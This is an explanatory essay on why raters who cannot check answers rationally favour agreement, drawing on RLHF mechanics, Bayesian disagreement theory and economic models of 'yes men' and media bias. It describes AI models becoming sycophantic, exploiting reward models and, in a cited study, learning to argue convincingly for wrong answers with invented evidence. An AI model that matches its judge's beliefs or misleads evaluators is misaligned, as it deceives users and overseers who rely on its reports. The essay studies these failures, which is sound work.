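# Why an evaluator unable to verify answers rationally rewards agreement

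## How answers that nobody can check are scored in AI training

Preference-based training uses judgements instead of an answer key to improve an AI language model. Judges compare answers the model has written, and engineers then adjust the model to write more answers like the ones the judges preferred. Much of the method's appeal is that nobody has to know the correct answer in advance. But a judge who cannot find out which answer is correct has to go by which one seems correct, and what seems correct depends partly on what the judge already believes.

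Suppose a contractor has three minutes to compare two answers to the question of whether amoxicillin, a common antibiotic, makes the contraceptive pill less reliable. The first answer is yes and the second is no. Both are fluent and mention studies. The contractor isn't a doctor and has no time to read the studies, but she remembers a pharmacist's warning about antibiotics and the pill, and thinks it was probably right. She wants to choose the correct answer, and the warning is the best evidence she has, so she marks the first answer as better.

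Real raters work under similar conditions. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that Google had told an outsourcing firm not to let the people rating its Gemini model skip prompts outside their expertise, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. Earlier guidelines had told raters to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. According to Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, a single OpenAI project can include more than ten thousand contractors, and the rules forbid them to use AI for the work, which removes one quick way to look things up.

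### From comparisons to a trained model

The best-known form of preference-based training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, in three stages that are still standard.

Engineers start with a model that has learned to continue text and fine-tune it on example answers that people wrote. The model then produces several answers to the same prompt, and a labeller ranks them. The InstructGPT labellers, a team of about 40 contractors, ranked between four and nine answers at a time. Every ranking breaks down into pairs, so four answers yield six comparisons and nine yield thirty-six. Each judgement that one answer is better than another is a label.

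Asking a person about every answer the model writes during training would cost far too much, so the engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the labels. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The difference between two answers' numbers is the log-odds that a labeller would prefer one to the other:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

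If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a labeller will choose A is 50%. If A's score is higher by one, the predicted chance is about 73%.

In the last stage, a reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting far from the original language model. The penalty is needed because the reward model only imitates the labellers, and a language model optimised hard against it will exploit its faults. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that companies running these systems in production usually keep updating the preference data and reward models. Some developers leave out the reward model. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) describes the main alternative, direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model directly on the preference pairs.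 Others replace the human labeller with an AI model, which is cheaper but may pass on its own biases. Like the contractor with the antibiotic question, an AI judge that cannot check an answer has only its prior opinion and the text to go on.

Correctness does not appear in the formula above and can enter only through the labels. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) makes this explicit by separating three quantities: whether an answer is correct, how a person rates it, and how the reward model scores it. Training increases the reward model's score. This raises human ratings if the reward model imitates human raters well, and it raises correctness only to the extent that people rate correct answers higher.

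How far judges' labels can be trusted depends partly on what kind of errors the judges make. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview of the method, treats labels as noisy observations of the answers' underlying quality. Collecting more labels averages out errors that are independent from one judge to the next, but not a misconception that most judges share. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which is only mildly reassuring because people who are wrong in the same way also agree.

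Preference-based training does not necessarily make models less truthful overall. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers more often than GPT-3, the model it was built on. Companies also don't rely on judges' preferences alone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) includes correctness, safety and whether users like the answers among the things the company tries to reward. The difficulty is confined to answers whose correctness can't be tested independently.

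### Sycophancy, and whom the model agrees with

A language model is sycophantic when it gives the answer a person believes or wants instead of the one it has best reason to think true. The term keeps some of its everyday meaning in AI research. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces it to Cotra's 2021 description of people who do whatever keeps you happy in the short term, regardless of the later consequences. Most researchers now start from the definition in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which describes sycophancy as responses that match a user's beliefs rather than the truth.

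Under the definition in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), a response is sycophantic only if the user has expressed a belief or preference, the response moves towards it, and the move sacrifices independent judgement or needed correction. Warmth and sincere agreement don't count. A true answer can still be sycophantic if the model gave it because the user wanted it and would have given a false one just as readily. A response is harder to classify when the model is very unsure of the answer and moves towards a user who seems to know it. For this reason, *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) measures conformity against the model's own uncertainty, whereas some earlier tests counted any change of answer under pushback as sycophantic.

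Most definitions of sycophancy refer to agreement with the user, but in training the reward comes from the judge, who is often a different person. The InstructGPT labellers, for example, had not written most of the prompts they judged. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, describes a similar arrangement at OpenAI today, in which contractors read a real ChatGPT user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of replies. Suppose the user believes that antibiotics weaken the contraceptive pill and the contractor believes they don't. The contractor will think a reply that echoes the user is wrong, and will reward agreement with their own view instead, unless they give credit for being supportive.

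In other arrangements, the user and the judge are the same person. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers talked with Anthropic's models and chose between two replies at each turn. ChatGPT users also judge replies to their own prompts when they press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) calls this author-coupled labelling. Because the judge wrote the prompt, it contains clues to the judge's opinion, so a model can agree with the judge by agreeing with the user.

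In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the release. OpenAI said that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies and probably amplified the sycophancy, though the update also included several other changes. The episode is weak evidence about judges who cannot check answers, because much of the behaviour consisted of validating doubts and fuelling anger. People may reward that because they enjoy it, whether or not they can check the facts.

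### Checking, not bothering to check, and being unable to

Verifying an answer means finding out whether it is correct in a way that does not depend on the judge's prior opinion of it. Programming is the clearest case. Each problem in the coding benchmark that Wen and colleagues used has 34 tests on average, and a program fails unless it passes them all. When the tests are good, the judge's prior opinion of the program does not affect the score.

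Some judges don't check answers even when they could. Bai and colleagues did not expect their crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and the crowdworkers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work, which they could have discovered by clicking. A contractor who has worked for several AI companies told Cox about choosing at random without paying attention, or picking the worst reply on purpose. Explaining bad labels like these doesn't require a theory of rational judgement, and better pay, more time or closer supervision would improve them.

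The contractor with the antibiotic question is in a different position, because she can't find out the answer in three minutes, however carefully she works. The following argument is about judges like her.

Whether a judge can check an answer depends on the judge's time, tools and skill as well as on the question. Wen and colleagues gave experienced readers three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question was right. The readers could consult a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and a model's argument for one of the answers. Three to five people who had read without a time limit had already determined the correct answers. The readers had a reason to try, since they earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. When they judged a model that had not yet been through RLHF, they were still wrong 41 to 43% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

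The researchers then trained the model with RLHF in two separate runs, each with its own reward model. Approval of its answers rose by 6 points in one run and 9.4 in the other, while its accuracy barely changed. The readers' error rate rose to 58.5% and 48.2% respectively. So the person who supplies the label may be unable to check an answer that careful readers could check with more time, and training can widen the gap between what that person approves and what is correct. The experiment is weaker evidence about agreement, because the readers had little prior opinion about the unfamiliar passages and the model seems to have learned to argue for wrong answers, sometimes with invented evidence.

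### The argument in steps

The case that inability to verify rewards agreement runs as follows.

1. The judge has no way of finding out whether the answer is correct.
2. The judge therefore scores the answer by its plausibility, meaning the probability, given everything the judge knows, that it is correct.
3. That probability depends on the judge's prior belief, the probability the judge gave to each possible answer before seeing this one.
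4. Other things being equal, an answer that agrees with the judge's prior belief therefore scores higher than one that contradicts it.
5. An answerer optimised for the score learns to give the answer the judge already believes, including on questions where it has better information than the judge.
6. Only verification removes this incentive, because only verification makes the score independent of what the judge believed beforehand.

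In the pill example, a model with good grounds for thinking that amoxicillin makes no difference loses the comparison if it says so, and would have won by repeating the pharmacist's warning. The contractor has done nothing wrong. She does not enjoy being agreed with, and she would have accepted the other answer if she could have confirmed it. The incentive to agree comes from her inability to verify the answer, so it should persist even when judges are careful and unbiased.

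Showing that unverified scoring favours agreement does not establish the last step, that only verification would help. Two rival views challenge different parts of the argument.

Cox reports that the instructions in Project Lily have contractors train ChatGPT to be less sycophantic. That should work against flattery, which a contractor can see on the page. It is less obvious how it works for factual replies, since a contractor who does not know whether the user is right cannot tell deserved from sycophantic agreement. Companies that give such instructions are acting on something like the view that better labels would remove the incentive to agree. On this view, judges favour agreement because they like hearing their opinions confirmed, or because they are hurried or badly instructed. A company that recruits better judges, or corrects statistically for their bias, would then get a reward that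 no longer favours agreement.

The other view accepts that judges cannot check answers but holds that they do not need to. Economists have devised scoring rules, called peer prediction, that reward honest answers by comparing them with other people's answers, without anyone knowing the correct one. If such rules carry over to AI training, true answers can be rewarded without verification. RLHF researchers have long suspected that judges' preferences are a poor basis for training honesty in particular. Bai and colleagues wrote in 2022 that other techniques might train it better, and pointed out that a great many sources of truth do not rest on human judgement. That remark is consistent with the structural claim, since a source of truth outside anyone's judgement is a means of verification. Peer prediction is a harder challenge to the claim because it uses only people's reports.

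The dispute is therefore about two questions. The first is why judges favour agreement. Careful judges should stop doing so if the cause is vanity or haste, but not if the cause is that they cannot check the answers. The second is what, short of full verification, would be enough to stop it, perhaps a clever scoring rule or a check on a small fraction of the answers.

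## The case that agreement is evidence of correctness

If two people separately answer a yes/no question, and each is right more often than not, an answer they agree on is more likely to be correct than either person's answer alone. A judge who can't check an answer can still use this fact by comparing the answer with her own opinion.

### Two opinions and Bayes' rule

Let the judge's opinion be right with probability p and the answerer's with probability a. Assume that their errors are independent, so that finding out whether the judge was right would not change the chance that the answerer was. On a yes/no question they agree if both are right, which has probability pa, or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − a). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the probability that an agreeing answer is correct:

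$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)(1-a)}$$

If they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the probability that it is the answerer is

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{disagree}) = \frac{(1-p)a}{(1-p)a + p(1-a)}$$

Suppose, as an illustration, that the judge is right 70% of the time and the answerer 90%. An answer that agrees with the judge is then correct with probability 0.63/0.66, or 0.955. One that disagrees is correct with probability 0.27/0.34, or 0.794. A judge who scores answers by their plausibility will give the agreeing answer the higher score. Over 100 questions, the answers would on average fall out like this:

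| | Answerer right | Answerer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge right (70 questions) | 63 answers, each scoring 0.955 | 7 answers, each scoring 0.794 |
| Judge wrong (30 questions) | 27 answers, each scoring 0.794 | 3 answers, each scoring 0.955 |

This judge knows that the answerer is much better informed, and she isn't too vain to change her mind when they disagree. She does so because the answerer is right in 27 of the 34 disagreements and she is right in only 7. But she must be less sure of an answer when one good source supports it and another opposes it than when both support it.

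The judge starts with odds of 7 to 3 in favour of her own opinion, and a 90% accurate answerer multiplies the odds of whatever it asserts by 9. If the answer agrees with her, its odds of being correct become 63 to 3, or 21 to 1. If it disagrees, its odds start at 3 to 7 and become 27 to 7, a little under 4 to 1. The factor of 9 is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the judge's prior belief.

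The effect is similar on questions with more than two possible answers. Suppose there are four options and each party, when wrong, is equally likely to choose any of the three wrong ones. The probability that the answer is correct is now 0.984 if the two agree and 0.75 if they disagree. The first figure is higher than with two options because parties who are both wrong agree only if they choose the same wrong answer, which happens on 1 question in 100. The second is lower because the two can now disagree and both be wrong.

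### When the judge has no opinion, or the wrong one

If p is 0.5, the judge's opinion is no better than a coin toss, so a match with it carries no information. Both formulas reduce to a, and agreeing and dissenting answers get the same score. A judge who can't check answers therefore has reason to prefer agreement only if she also has an opinion she has some reason to trust. The preference grows quickly with her confidence. With the same 90% accurate answerer, a judge who is 60% sure scores agreement at 0.931 and dissent at 0.857, while one who is 90% sure scores them at 0.988 and 0.5. A contractor who had never heard anything about antibiotics and the contraceptive pill would have no reason to prefer either answer on this ground, though she might still prefer the better-written one.

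At the other extreme, her opinion may be firm and mistaken. A judge is calibrated if, of all the claims she considers 70% likely, 70% turn out to be true, and likewise for every other probability. The judge in the table is calibrated, and so are her scores. Of the 66 answers she scores at 0.955, 63 are correct, and of the 34 she scores at 0.794, 27 are correct. Yet on the 30 questions where her prior misleads her, all 27 correct answers get the lower score and all 3 wrong answers get the higher one. Because calibration is about averages, calibrated scores can still rank answers the wrong way round on every question where the judge is mistaken, which are also the questions where a better-informed answerer could have taught her something.

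### Shared mistakes

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the judge and the answerer err independently. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, state the corresponding condition for measuring instruments. Once you know whether the thing they are meant to detect is present, one instrument's reading tells you nothing more about another's. They prove that under this condition a second positive reading always adds support to the hypothesis, even if neither instrument is fully reliable. Here, the judge's opinion is one of the two instruments.

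The condition may fail for people and language models because they learn from some of the same sources. If the pharmacist's warning appears on enough leaflets and web pages, a model may repeat it for the same reason the contractor believes it. Their agreement then provides little more evidence than the shared source does alone.

Agreement is evidence of correctness as long as the judge is more likely to agree with a correct answer than with an incorrect one. In the example where the judge is 70% accurate, the answerer is 90% accurate and their errors are independent, she agrees with 70% of the correct answers and 30% of the incorrect ones. If she instead shares three quarters of the answerer's mistakes, with both accuracies unchanged, she agrees with 75% of the correct answers and 75% of the incorrect ones, so agreement is not evidence either way. With more overlap than that, disagreement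 becomes the better sign of correctness. If she shares all of the answerer's mistakes, the answers she agrees with are correct 87.5% of the time, and the answers she disagrees with are always correct, because the answerer disagrees with her only when she is wrong.

Whether agreement is evidence of correctness depends on how much the errors of judges and models overlap, which will vary by subject. The evidence is weakest where a misconception is widespread. A judge who doesn't know the size of the overlap and treats the answerer's errors as independent of her own will overrate agreement. The independence assumption fails completely if the answerer has learned to copy the judge, since it would then agree whether or not she was right.

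### Comparing two answers

When a judge compares two answers instead of scoring one, her prior can decide the outcome. Suppose one source says yes, another says no, and each has accuracy a. The chance of getting this pair of answers is a(1 − a) if the truth is yes, since the first source must be right and the second wrong, and (1 − a)a if the truth is no. These are equal, so the pair leaves the probability of yes unchanged, and she picks whichever answer she already thought more likely.

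In RLHF, both answers usually come from the same model, so their errors are hardly independent. The cancellation still holds because it requires only that "first right, second wrong" be as likely as the reverse, and nothing distinguishes two samples from one model in advance. Real answers also give reasons, and the cancellation assumes that the judge can't tell good reasons from bad. If she can, she has begun to check the answers.

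When two sources disagree, the one that contradicts the judge's prior must be much more reliable to overcome even a moderate prior. Suppose the judge is 70% sure of yes, a source with 80% accuracy says yes, and an independent source with 90% accuracy says no. The second source makes half as many mistakes as the first, but yes is still slightly more probable, at 51%. A judge who reasons perfectly therefore picks the less reliable source's answer.

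The labels exaggerate the effect further because they don't record confidence. A labeller who is 51% sure that one answer is better gives the same label as one who is 99% sure. If most labellers lean the same way, the labels are nearly unanimous, and the reward model learns a large difference in score even though each labeller may have felt only a slight preference.

### Is the judge being rational?

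For a single comparison, the contractor's choice is hard to fault. If she is 70% sure of one answer and can't learn anything more, picking it gives her a 70% chance of being right. But a judge who grades other people by whether they agree with her looks like a teacher who marks an exam using her own guesses as the answer key. Philosophers who study disagreement have worked out when this is wrong and why.

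Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, imagines that you and a friend judge a long series of horse races. You begin by thinking that you are equally good at it, and nobody ever tells you which horse won. Suppose that whenever you disagree, you are 70% confident that you are right. After enough disagreements, you would have to conclude that your friend had made most of the mistakes and that you were the better judge, although you had learned only that you disagree. Elga considers this absurd. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning bootstrapping, and it resembles concluding that your colour vision works because every wall you look at is the colour it looks.

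Elga's own view is that when someone disagrees with you, you should set aside your reasoning about the question and consider how likely you would have thought, in advance, that you would be right in a disagreement of that kind. Your confidence that you are right should equal that probability, which is 50% if you regard the other person as your equal.

The calculation with Bayes' rule is consistent with this advice. The judge who is right 70% of the time knows in advance that she will be right in only 7 of every 34 disagreements with a 90% accurate answerer, so she gives the dissenting answer a 0.794 probability of being correct, as Elga's rule requires. If the answerer is also right only 70% of the time, the answer's probability of being correct is 0.5 when they disagree and 0.845 when they agree. Someone who follows Elga's view and gives her own opinion no special weight will therefore still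 score agreement higher than disagreement.

Christensen (2011), in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, reaches the same conclusion from an everyday case. Two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads. They have equally good track records, which they have checked with a calculator. One gets $43 and the other $45, so the first should become much less confident in $43. Christensen adds that if the friend had also got $43, the first should have become more confident. He doesn't expect this to be controversial, even among philosophers who think we may often hold our ground when others disagree.

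Christensen's independence principle separates this legitimate use of agreement from the illegitimate one. When you decide whether to revise your opinion on a question in light of someone else's, you may not use the reasoning behind your own opinion to assess how far to trust theirs. The contractor would violate the principle if she reasoned that antibiotics weaken the pill, so the second answer is wrong and its disagreement gives her no reason to doubt herself. She can instead start from a fixed estimate of the answerer's reliability and count her own opinion once, with its proper uncertainty.

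A judge who uses agreement to find out who is reliable can rank a worse answerer above a better one. Suppose a judge who is right on 70 questions out of 100 compares two answerers. The first is right on 80, and the judge makes all 20 of its mistakes too. The second is right on 90 and makes its mistakes independently of hers. The first will agree with her on 90 questions and the second on about 66, so if she ranks them by agreement, she will put the first well ahead even though it makes twice as many mistakes. A company runs the same risk if it compares two models by how often judges approve of answers the judges can't check.

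### Judging a source by what it reports

Philosophers who study testimony with probability theory have a reply to Elga. On their accounts, it is reasonable to trust a source less after it tells you something implausible, even if you can't find out whether it was true. If an acquaintance tells you that vaccines cause autism, you may become slightly less sure that they don't, and you will also trust the acquaintance less as a source.

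Bovens and Hartmann defend a systematic account of this kind in their book *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). In their model, a source is either perfectly reliable or no better than a random device, and the listener doesn't know which. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, set out what follows from a single report. Let h be the probability the listener gives to a claim before the source makes it, t her initial trust, meaning the probability that the source is reliable, and g the probability that an unreliable source would make the claim anyway. After hearing the claim, her trust should be

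$$t' = \frac{ht}{ht + (1-t)g}$$

Trust rises if h is greater than g, meaning that she thought the claim more likely to be true than a random output was to assert it. Suppose t is 0.8 and g is 0.5, so the source is right 90% of the time overall, like the answerer in the earlier example. A judge who is 70% sure the answer is yes will raise her trust from 0.80 to about 0.85 if the source says yes, and lower it to about 0.71 if the source says no. Her scores for yes and no are 0.955 and 0.794, as before.

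Marking down a source for contradicting you follows from the ordinary rules of probability, although it looks like the practice Elga condemned. In the horse-race case, you have as much reason to doubt yourself as to doubt your friend, so a disagreement should lower your opinion of both equally. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, the listener's 70% already accounts for all her doubts about herself, and only the source's reliability is in question. Whether a judge may mark down a source that contradicts her therefore depends on whether she has a separate reason to trust her own opinion more.

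Christensen uses an example about almanacs to show how powerful such a reason can be. Nearly all almanacs are 98% accurate, but 1 in 100 comes from a careless publisher and is almost always wrong. You are sure that yours is a good one. If a stranger's almanac contradicts it on a single fact, you should lose much of your confidence in that fact. With two possible answers and independent errors, your confidence falls from 98% to about 60%. But if the stranger's almanac contradicts yours on 17 facts in a row, you should conclude that the stranger has a bad one and go back to trusting yours on all 17. Disagreement alone justifies this conclusion because you already knew where your almanac came from. A judge without such assurance about her own opinions could conclude only that one of the two parties was very unreliable.

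Elga also gives agreement a role in deciding whom to trust, for much the same reason. Suppose two friends, Ann and Beth, disagree about abortion and have already disagreed about many related questions, such as whether people have souls. Ann may think Beth is thoughtful and well informed, but she also thinks Beth has been wrong about most of the related questions, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion. Elga accepts that, in practice, we therefore defer most to people who already share our views on related questions. One objection is that Ann isn't entitled to assume she was right about those questions either. Elga replies that if Ann sets aside her views on all these questions, including abortion, she has too little left to form a definite opinion of Beth's judgement. Christensen doubts this, since Ann would still know that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the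 arguments.

An answerer that sees a whole subject differently from the judge would contradict her on many related questions at once. On Elga's account, she could reasonably take each contradiction as a reason to discount the others. This is an uncomfortable result for anyone hoping that judges will give such an answerer a fair hearing.

Merdes and colleagues used simulations to test how well listeners can identify reliable sources by judging reports against their expectations. Each simulated listener began with mild trust in one source and received ten reports from it about a single hypothesis. The sources ranged from always right to always wrong. Listeners using this strategy updated both their belief in the hypothesis and their trust in the source after every report. The researchers compared two versions of the strategy, one based on Bovens and Hartmann's model, with a listener that never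 changed its trust. The accuracy of the final beliefs differed surprisingly little. None of the listeners coped with consistently wrong sources, because they treated consistent reports from a source they already trusted as confirmation.

Telling the listeners how often the hypothesis was true helped them estimate how reliable the sources were, but it improved their beliefs much less. When their expectations were very strong, they almost entirely ignored the reports. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model can establish a source's reliability without a record of which earlier reports turned out to be true.

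So "rationally" is justified, but in a limited sense. Given her prior belief and what she knows about the answerer, the judge is right to score agreement higher, provided she and the answerer don't share too many errors. The prior itself may still be unreasonable, as Christensen points out in reply to Kelly (2010). Kelly objects in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence* that if equals simply split the difference, irrational beliefs can become reasonable through averaging alone. In one of his cases, as Christensen retells it, two people have evidence that supports a claim to degree 0.2, misread it as supporting 0.7 and 0.9, and settle on 0.8. Christensen replies that they have responded properly to the disagreement and badly to everything else. Likewise, a contractor who was careless in accepting the pharmacist's warning may still draw the right conclusion from an answer that matches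 it.

The wider dispute about disagreement is not settled. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) presents counterexamples to Christensen's principle and proposes a revised version. *More hope for conciliationism* leaves open whether evidence of our own fallibility should change our beliefs about the matter at hand, but argues that if it should, we should probably move towards the views of equals who disagree with us. The case for scoring agreement higher doesn't depend on the outcome, because it needs only the much less disputed claim that a reliable person's agreement should make you more confident.

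### What a track record changes

A judge who can't check the answer in front of her may still know how often the answerer has been right before. Merdes and colleagues call this outcome-based estimation, as opposed to estimation from what the judge expects. Pregnancy tests are their example: we know how reliable they are because, in time, it becomes clear who was pregnant. A good record raises the score of a dissenting answer considerably. For a judge who is right 70% of the time and answerers whose errors are independent of hers, the scores are:

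| Answerer's known accuracy | Score if it agrees | Score if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.700 | 0.300 |
| 60% | 0.778 | 0.391 |
| 90% | 0.955 | 0.794 |
| 99% | 0.996 | 0.977 |

Improving the answerer's record from 60% to 99% shrinks the gap between agreement and dissent from almost 0.39 to about 0.02. Some gap remains, because in every row the odds that an agreeing answer is correct are about 5.4 times those for a dissenting one. Only a perfect record would make the judge's opinion irrelevant to this score. But if she only marked answers as probably right or probably wrong, an answerer she knew to be more accurate than herself would pass every time, whether or not it agreed with her.

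An answerer's track record has to come from verifying other answers, and it is useful only if those answers resemble the one in question. Elga notes that you might regard someone as your equal in arithmetic but not in arguments about euthanasia. Similarly, a model's success on programming problems, which tests can verify, may be a poor guide to its accuracy on drug interactions. Answerers also have the fewest chances to earn a record on the questions that judges find hardest to check.

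A model's track record doesn't help an evaluator choose between two of its answers, because the same accuracy applies to both, whether it is 60% or 99%. If a model that is right 99% of the time says once that amoxicillin weakens the pill and once that it doesn't, the contractor knows that one answer is one of its rare mistakes. She can't tell which from the record, so she has only what the pharmacist told her to go on.

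## Why rewarding agreement teaches the answerer to match the judge

Training uses the judge's scores to change the answers, so an answerer that would otherwise give its own best answer can learn to give the one the judge believes. This can raise its score without making it more accurate.

In the earlier example, the judge is right 70% of the time and the answerer 90%, with independent errors. If the answerer always gives its own best answer, its scores average 0.90. If it always repeats the judge's opinion and she doesn't notice, every answer gets the 0.955 she gives to answers she agrees with. Its average score goes up while its accuracy falls from 90% to 70%.

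Economists described this problem in offices and newspapers years before anyone trained a language model on human ratings.

### Paying a worker to agree with the boss

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) explains why workers conform to their supervisors' opinions, and it does not assume that supervisors enjoy the agreement. Workers conform because the firm has to motivate them to work hard and has only a supervisor's opinion by which to measure the results.

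The economist Robin Hanson explains the model plainly in *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. A boss needs to estimate some quantity, such as the best value for a design parameter. A worker can investigate it, and the harder the worker tries, the smaller the error in the worker's estimate. The boss has a rougher estimate of her own. If nobody will ever learn the true value, she can't pay for accuracy, so she pays the worker more the closer the worker's estimate comes to hers.

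This scheme is sensible as long as the worker knows nothing about the boss's estimate. Her estimate is probably near the truth, so the worker's best way to get close to it is to get close to the truth. The scheme becomes a problem when the worker can also find out what the boss thinks.

Suppose the boss wants to know how many weeks a project will take. The worker investigates and estimates 20 weeks, with a typical error of one week. The boss's estimates have a typical error of two weeks. The worker then overhears a remark suggesting that she has 14 weeks in mind, and such hints are typically within a week of what she thinks. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, and the worker has nothing else to go on, the worker's best estimate of the project's length falls only to 19 weeks, because the boss's opinion is weak evidence about the project. But the worker's best estimate of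 the boss's number is 15, and the worker gives that answer because pay depends on her number.

Write σ_W for the worker's typical error, σ_B for the boss's and σ_H for the hint's. The weights the worker should give the hint, when estimating the boss's number and when estimating the truth, are

$$w_{\text{boss}} = \frac{\sigma_W^2+\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_W^2+\sigma_B^2+\sigma_H^2}, \qquad w_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\sigma_W^2}{\sigma_W^2+\sigma_B^2+\sigma_H^2}$$

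In the example these are 5/6 and 1/6. Their difference grows with σ_B, so the scheme distorts the worker's report most when the boss's judgement is poor, which is when she most needs the report.

The worker also has a reason to study the boss instead of the project. Making pay more sensitive to closeness encourages both kinds of effort. A flat wage encourages neither, but it gives the worker no reason to shade the report. Prendergast shows that a firm may therefore do best to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, reach a similar conclusion about supervisors who play favourites. Monitoring supervisors' decisions directly creates yes men, among other problems, so firms tend to make pay less sensitive to performance instead.

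In RLHF, the closest equivalent to weakening the incentive to match the judge is increasing the penalty for drifting from the original language model. A heavier penalty preserves more of the original model's answers, including correct ones that judges would mark down. But the model also learns less from the judges about everything else, so it keeps more of the original model's faults.

In *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) dispute the claim that firms have to choose between effort and honesty. They show that a worker will both work hard and report truthfully under an optimally designed contract, which they call an integrity contract. The yes-man problem therefore depends on how the firm uses the boss's opinion to set pay. It arises when the firm pays workers for being close to her opinion, and a plausibility score rewards answers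 in roughly the same way.

### Hiding the boss's opinion

Hanson points out that, in Prendergast's model, a boss who announced her estimate in advance would lose all power to motivate the worker, who could just repeat it. She should therefore hide her opinion until the last moment. If she also compares workers' estimates with one another, she should try to keep them from discussing the question.

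Real bosses with yes men usually make their views clear instead of hiding them. Hanson offers two explanations. These bosses may want to show dominance, or they may have bosses of their own who can't check the estimates either and who judge a manager partly by whether her subordinates agree with her. If the second explanation is right, the manager reveals her opinion because she faces the same incentive as her workers.

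A company training a language model can follow Hanson's advice more easily than a manager can. It can remove users' opinions from prompts, or have someone other than the user judge the answers, so that the prompt contains fewer clues to what the judge thinks. This is like removing the overheard remark from the project example, so that the worker goes back to saying 20.

Hiding the judge's opinion works only if the answerer can't guess it. Anyone could guess what the contractor with the antibiotic question has heard about antibiotics and the pill without meeting her. A language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing, which is good evidence of what people commonly believe. The reward model makes guessing easier still, because pooling many people's labels leaves mainly the opinions they share. Hiding the judge's opinion should therefore help against a model that flatters individual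 users, but do little against one that repeats popular misconceptions.

### A newspaper that wants to look accurate

Prendergast's boss chooses to pay for agreement. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) describes a model in which nobody makes that choice, yet a newspaper still slants its reports towards what its readers already believe. The newspaper wants a reputation for accuracy, and its readers want only the truth.

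They start from the premise that readers reasonably trust a source less after it reports something surprising, as in Bovens and Hartmann's model. A newspaper that depends on its reputation may therefore hold back a report that scientists have achieved cold fusion, even if it believes the evidence.

The model has two possible states of the world, L and R, which might stand for "the new drug doesn't work" and "the new drug works". Each reader has to act on one or the other and gains only if the action fits the truth. A high-quality newspaper always learns the truth and prints it. A normal one receives a signal, l or r, that is sometimes wrong, and can print either story. The newspaper knows its type but readers don't, and its future profits rise with the probability they assign to its being high quality.

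| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Probability that readers give to R before reading | 0.7 |
| π | Probability that a normal newspaper's signal is correct | 0.8 |
| λ | Probability that readers give to the newspaper being high quality | 0.1 |
| μ | Probability that readers later learn the truth | Varies |

Gentzkow and Shapiro assume that θ is at least 0.5 but less than π, so readers lean towards R but would change their minds if they saw a contrary signal.

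When μ = 0, readers never learn the truth. They expect a high-quality newspaper to report R 70% of the time. If a normal newspaper printed its signals faithfully, they would expect it to report R only 62% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62), because its errors pull its reports towards an even split. A report of R is then mild evidence of quality. It raises the probability that the newspaper is high quality from 10% to 11.1%, while a report of L lowers it to 8.1%. A normal newspaper that receives the signal l would therefore do better to print R.

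It can't do so every time. If normal newspapers never printed L, then anyone who did print it would have to be high quality, and L would become the best possible story for a newspaper's reputation. The model settles into an equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, when both stories have the same effect on reputation. For that, a normal newspaper must print R exactly as often as readers expect a high-quality one to, which is with probability θ. If it prints all its r signals faithfully, it must misreport this share of its l signals:

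$$\text{bias} = \frac{(2\theta-1)(1-\pi)}{\theta(1-\pi)+(1-\theta)\pi}$$

In the example, a normal newspaper receives the signal l for 38 of every 100 stories. To print R 70 times instead of 62, it has to report 8 of those 38 contrary signals as R, or about 21%.

The bias is zero if readers have no leaning (θ = 0.5), and it grows as they become more confident. Better information reduces it. With π at 0.9 instead of 0.8, a normal newspaper misreports only about 12% of its contrary signals. Readers' initial trust, λ, does not appear in the formula, so even a tiny chance that the newspaper is high quality creates the full incentive to misreport.

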